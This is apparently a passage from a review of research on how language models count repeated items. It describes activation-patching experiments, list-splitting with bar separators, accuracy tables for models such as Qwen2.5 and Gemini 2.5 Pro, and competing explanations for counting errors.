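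To find out what determines where the model continues, the researchers used traces that list the cities without numbers. Suppose the passage lists Seoul, Beijing, Lima, Oslo and Cairo, and the model has just written "Lima". The researchers replaced the activations over "Lima" with those from a later point in the trace, where the model had just written "Oslo". The text still ended in "Lima", but the model usually continued with Cairo, leaving out Oslo. It skipped a city in this way in 24 of 30 Qwen trials and 21 of 30 Gemma trials. In control trials, where the researchers put back the model's own activations, this happened in none of the Qwen trials and two of the Gemma trials. After a successful skip, the next city was also the predicted one in 44 of 45 cases, without replacing any more activations.

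Shan and colleagues describe the transplanted state as a counter. It affects where the model continues, but they acknowledge that it also identifies the city. A model that looks for whatever follows Oslo in the passage would skip ahead in the same way without counting. The final total could separate the two explanations. If the model skips one of ten records, its trace contains nine cities. It should answer 10 if it uses a transplanted counter, but 9 if it counts the cities it wrote.

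Another comparison offers only weak evidence of a counter, for a similar reason. The researchers could read the running count from Qwen's activations 98% of the time at the end of each written item, compared with 46% at the records in the passage. But they chose traces in which the model had numbered the cities, so the activations may simply reflect the number it had just written.

The last step is to read the total from the trace. With the written reasoning held fixed, setting the activations of the original records to zero left accuracy unchanged, at 97% in Qwen and 70% in Gemma, while doing the same to the trace reduced it to 1% and 15%. By that stage the models no longer need the passage. They only have to copy the last number in the trace or, if it has no numbers, count the cities in a compact list instead of a long passage.

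Shan and colleagues also trained two small transformers from scratch to count up to ten target letters in shuffled text. The one that learned to list the letters before answering reached 95% accuracy, and the one that answered directly reached 21%. The target letters can repeat, so a model doesn't need the items to be all different to count them this way, at least when the text around them varies. Each model was trained only once.

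### Splitting a list into parts

Identical items become easier to count in steps when the prompt contains landmarks. Hasani and colleagues put vertical bars into the list, so that nine apples might appear as

> apple, apple, apple, apple | apple, apple | apple, apple, apple

The model writes "part 1: 4, part 2: 2, part 3: 3" and then adds the numbers to get 9. Each part is short enough to count directly and is labeled by its position in the list. The table shows the percentage of exact answers with and without the bars, and with and without written steps.

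| Model and list length | No bars, direct | No bars, steps | Bars, direct | Bars, steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, 11–20 | 38 | 45 | 20 | 95 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, 41–50 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 24 |
| Llama 3 8B, 11–20 | 80 | 29 | 8 | 84 |
| Llama 3 8B, 41–50 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 26 |
| GPT-4o, 91–100 | 24 | 26 | 11 | 86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 91–100 | 20 | 60 | 79 | 91 |

Except in Gemini, writing out the steps has little effect without the bars, and adding the bars alone mostly does harm. Gemini reasons before giving even its "direct" answers. These results are good evidence that models need a way to refer to part of the list, because the items are equally identical in every column.

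Several tests on Qwen2.5 7B support the idea that it counts each part separately. Decoding the activations showed a count that restarts after each bar. Setting the last item and comma of a part to zero made the model much less likely to write the right number for that part. The final answer depends on the written numbers. Suppose the steps are 7, 4 and 8 for one list (total 19) and 5, 6 and 3 for another (total 14). Swapping the activations around the second number should change the totals to 21 and 12, although the text stays the same. In such swaps, the original totals became very unlikely and the predicted ones much more likely. The predicted totals had an average log-probability of −2.9, or about 5%, so the switch was often incomplete.

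Hasani and colleagues argue that splitting a list into parts in principle removes the upper limit on counting, but accuracy still falls as lists get longer. In the smaller models each part has six to nine items, so a list of 11 to 20 has about two parts and one of 41 to 50 has about six. If Qwen2.5 made independent errors at the same rate in every part, 95% accuracy with two parts would imply about 86% with six, but the measured figure is 24%. The model must therefore get worse at counting the later parts, matching each count to its part, or adding the counts. The method also has little practical use as it stands, because a program that can split the list into parts of known size can count it.

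### What each explanation predicts

If the number of layers limits what a model can compute at once, written steps should help, because each new token gives the network another pass. The results for different words and for scattered records fit this explanation. For identical letters, proofs show that long runs of one token produce nearly identical vectors. This predicts that copying will break down too, and it does. The proofs don't explain why Sonnet 5 can copy runs five times as long as those it can count.

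A running count with limited capacity best explains the results on split lists, since each part stays within the limit. It also explains why writing out steps helps little when a list has no bars, because the model still needs the same running count to keep its place. The poor results on lists with many parts are harder to explain, because the count restarts at each bar.

An internal count that blurs as it grows should also benefit from writing, because the written numbers 60 and 61 are as distinct as 6 and 7. Shan and colleagues fitted a separate formula to each way of answering. For direct answers they used the Weber's-law formula. For written steps on a passage with $N$ records they assumed the same chance of failure $\gamma$ at every step, plus a fixed chance of failing for other reasons. Without that fixed part, accuracy is

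$$P(\text{exact}) = (1-\gamma)^N.$$

With a 1% risk of error at each step, a model would count 20 records correctly 82% of the time, and with a 5% risk only 36%. The formulas predicted median accuracy at counts left out of the fit with an $R^2$ of 0.83 for direct answers and 0.92 for written steps. These medians combine 12 groups of models, so they could hide sharp drops in individual ones, but the activations also support the formulas. At the answer position in Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 E4B, the ratio of noise to the gap between neighbouring counts was about eight times as large near ten records as near one, mainly because the gap was smaller.

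If the count is intact and the model only fails to turn it into an answer, a few extra tokens might be enough, even without a list. Garcia's results for Qwen3-8B seem to fit this explanation, with 91% accuracy when the model writes several tokens and 22% for the first token alone. But a first token can be wrong because it is a space or a word, so format may explain part of the difference. The correct answers that models reached without visible enumeration also fit the explanation. The reasoning version of Qwen 32B doesn't, because it reasons before it answers and is still far more accurate on even lengths than on odd ones.

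Ait Hou and colleagues see their success with enumeration as a sign that the model has a way to count and that its errors are habits in its output. However, enumeration also gives the model a new list to count, so this success doesn't show that the original count was intact. A researcher could test this by having the model write the same number of unrelated words before it answers. If that helped as much as listing the items, the count must have been there already.
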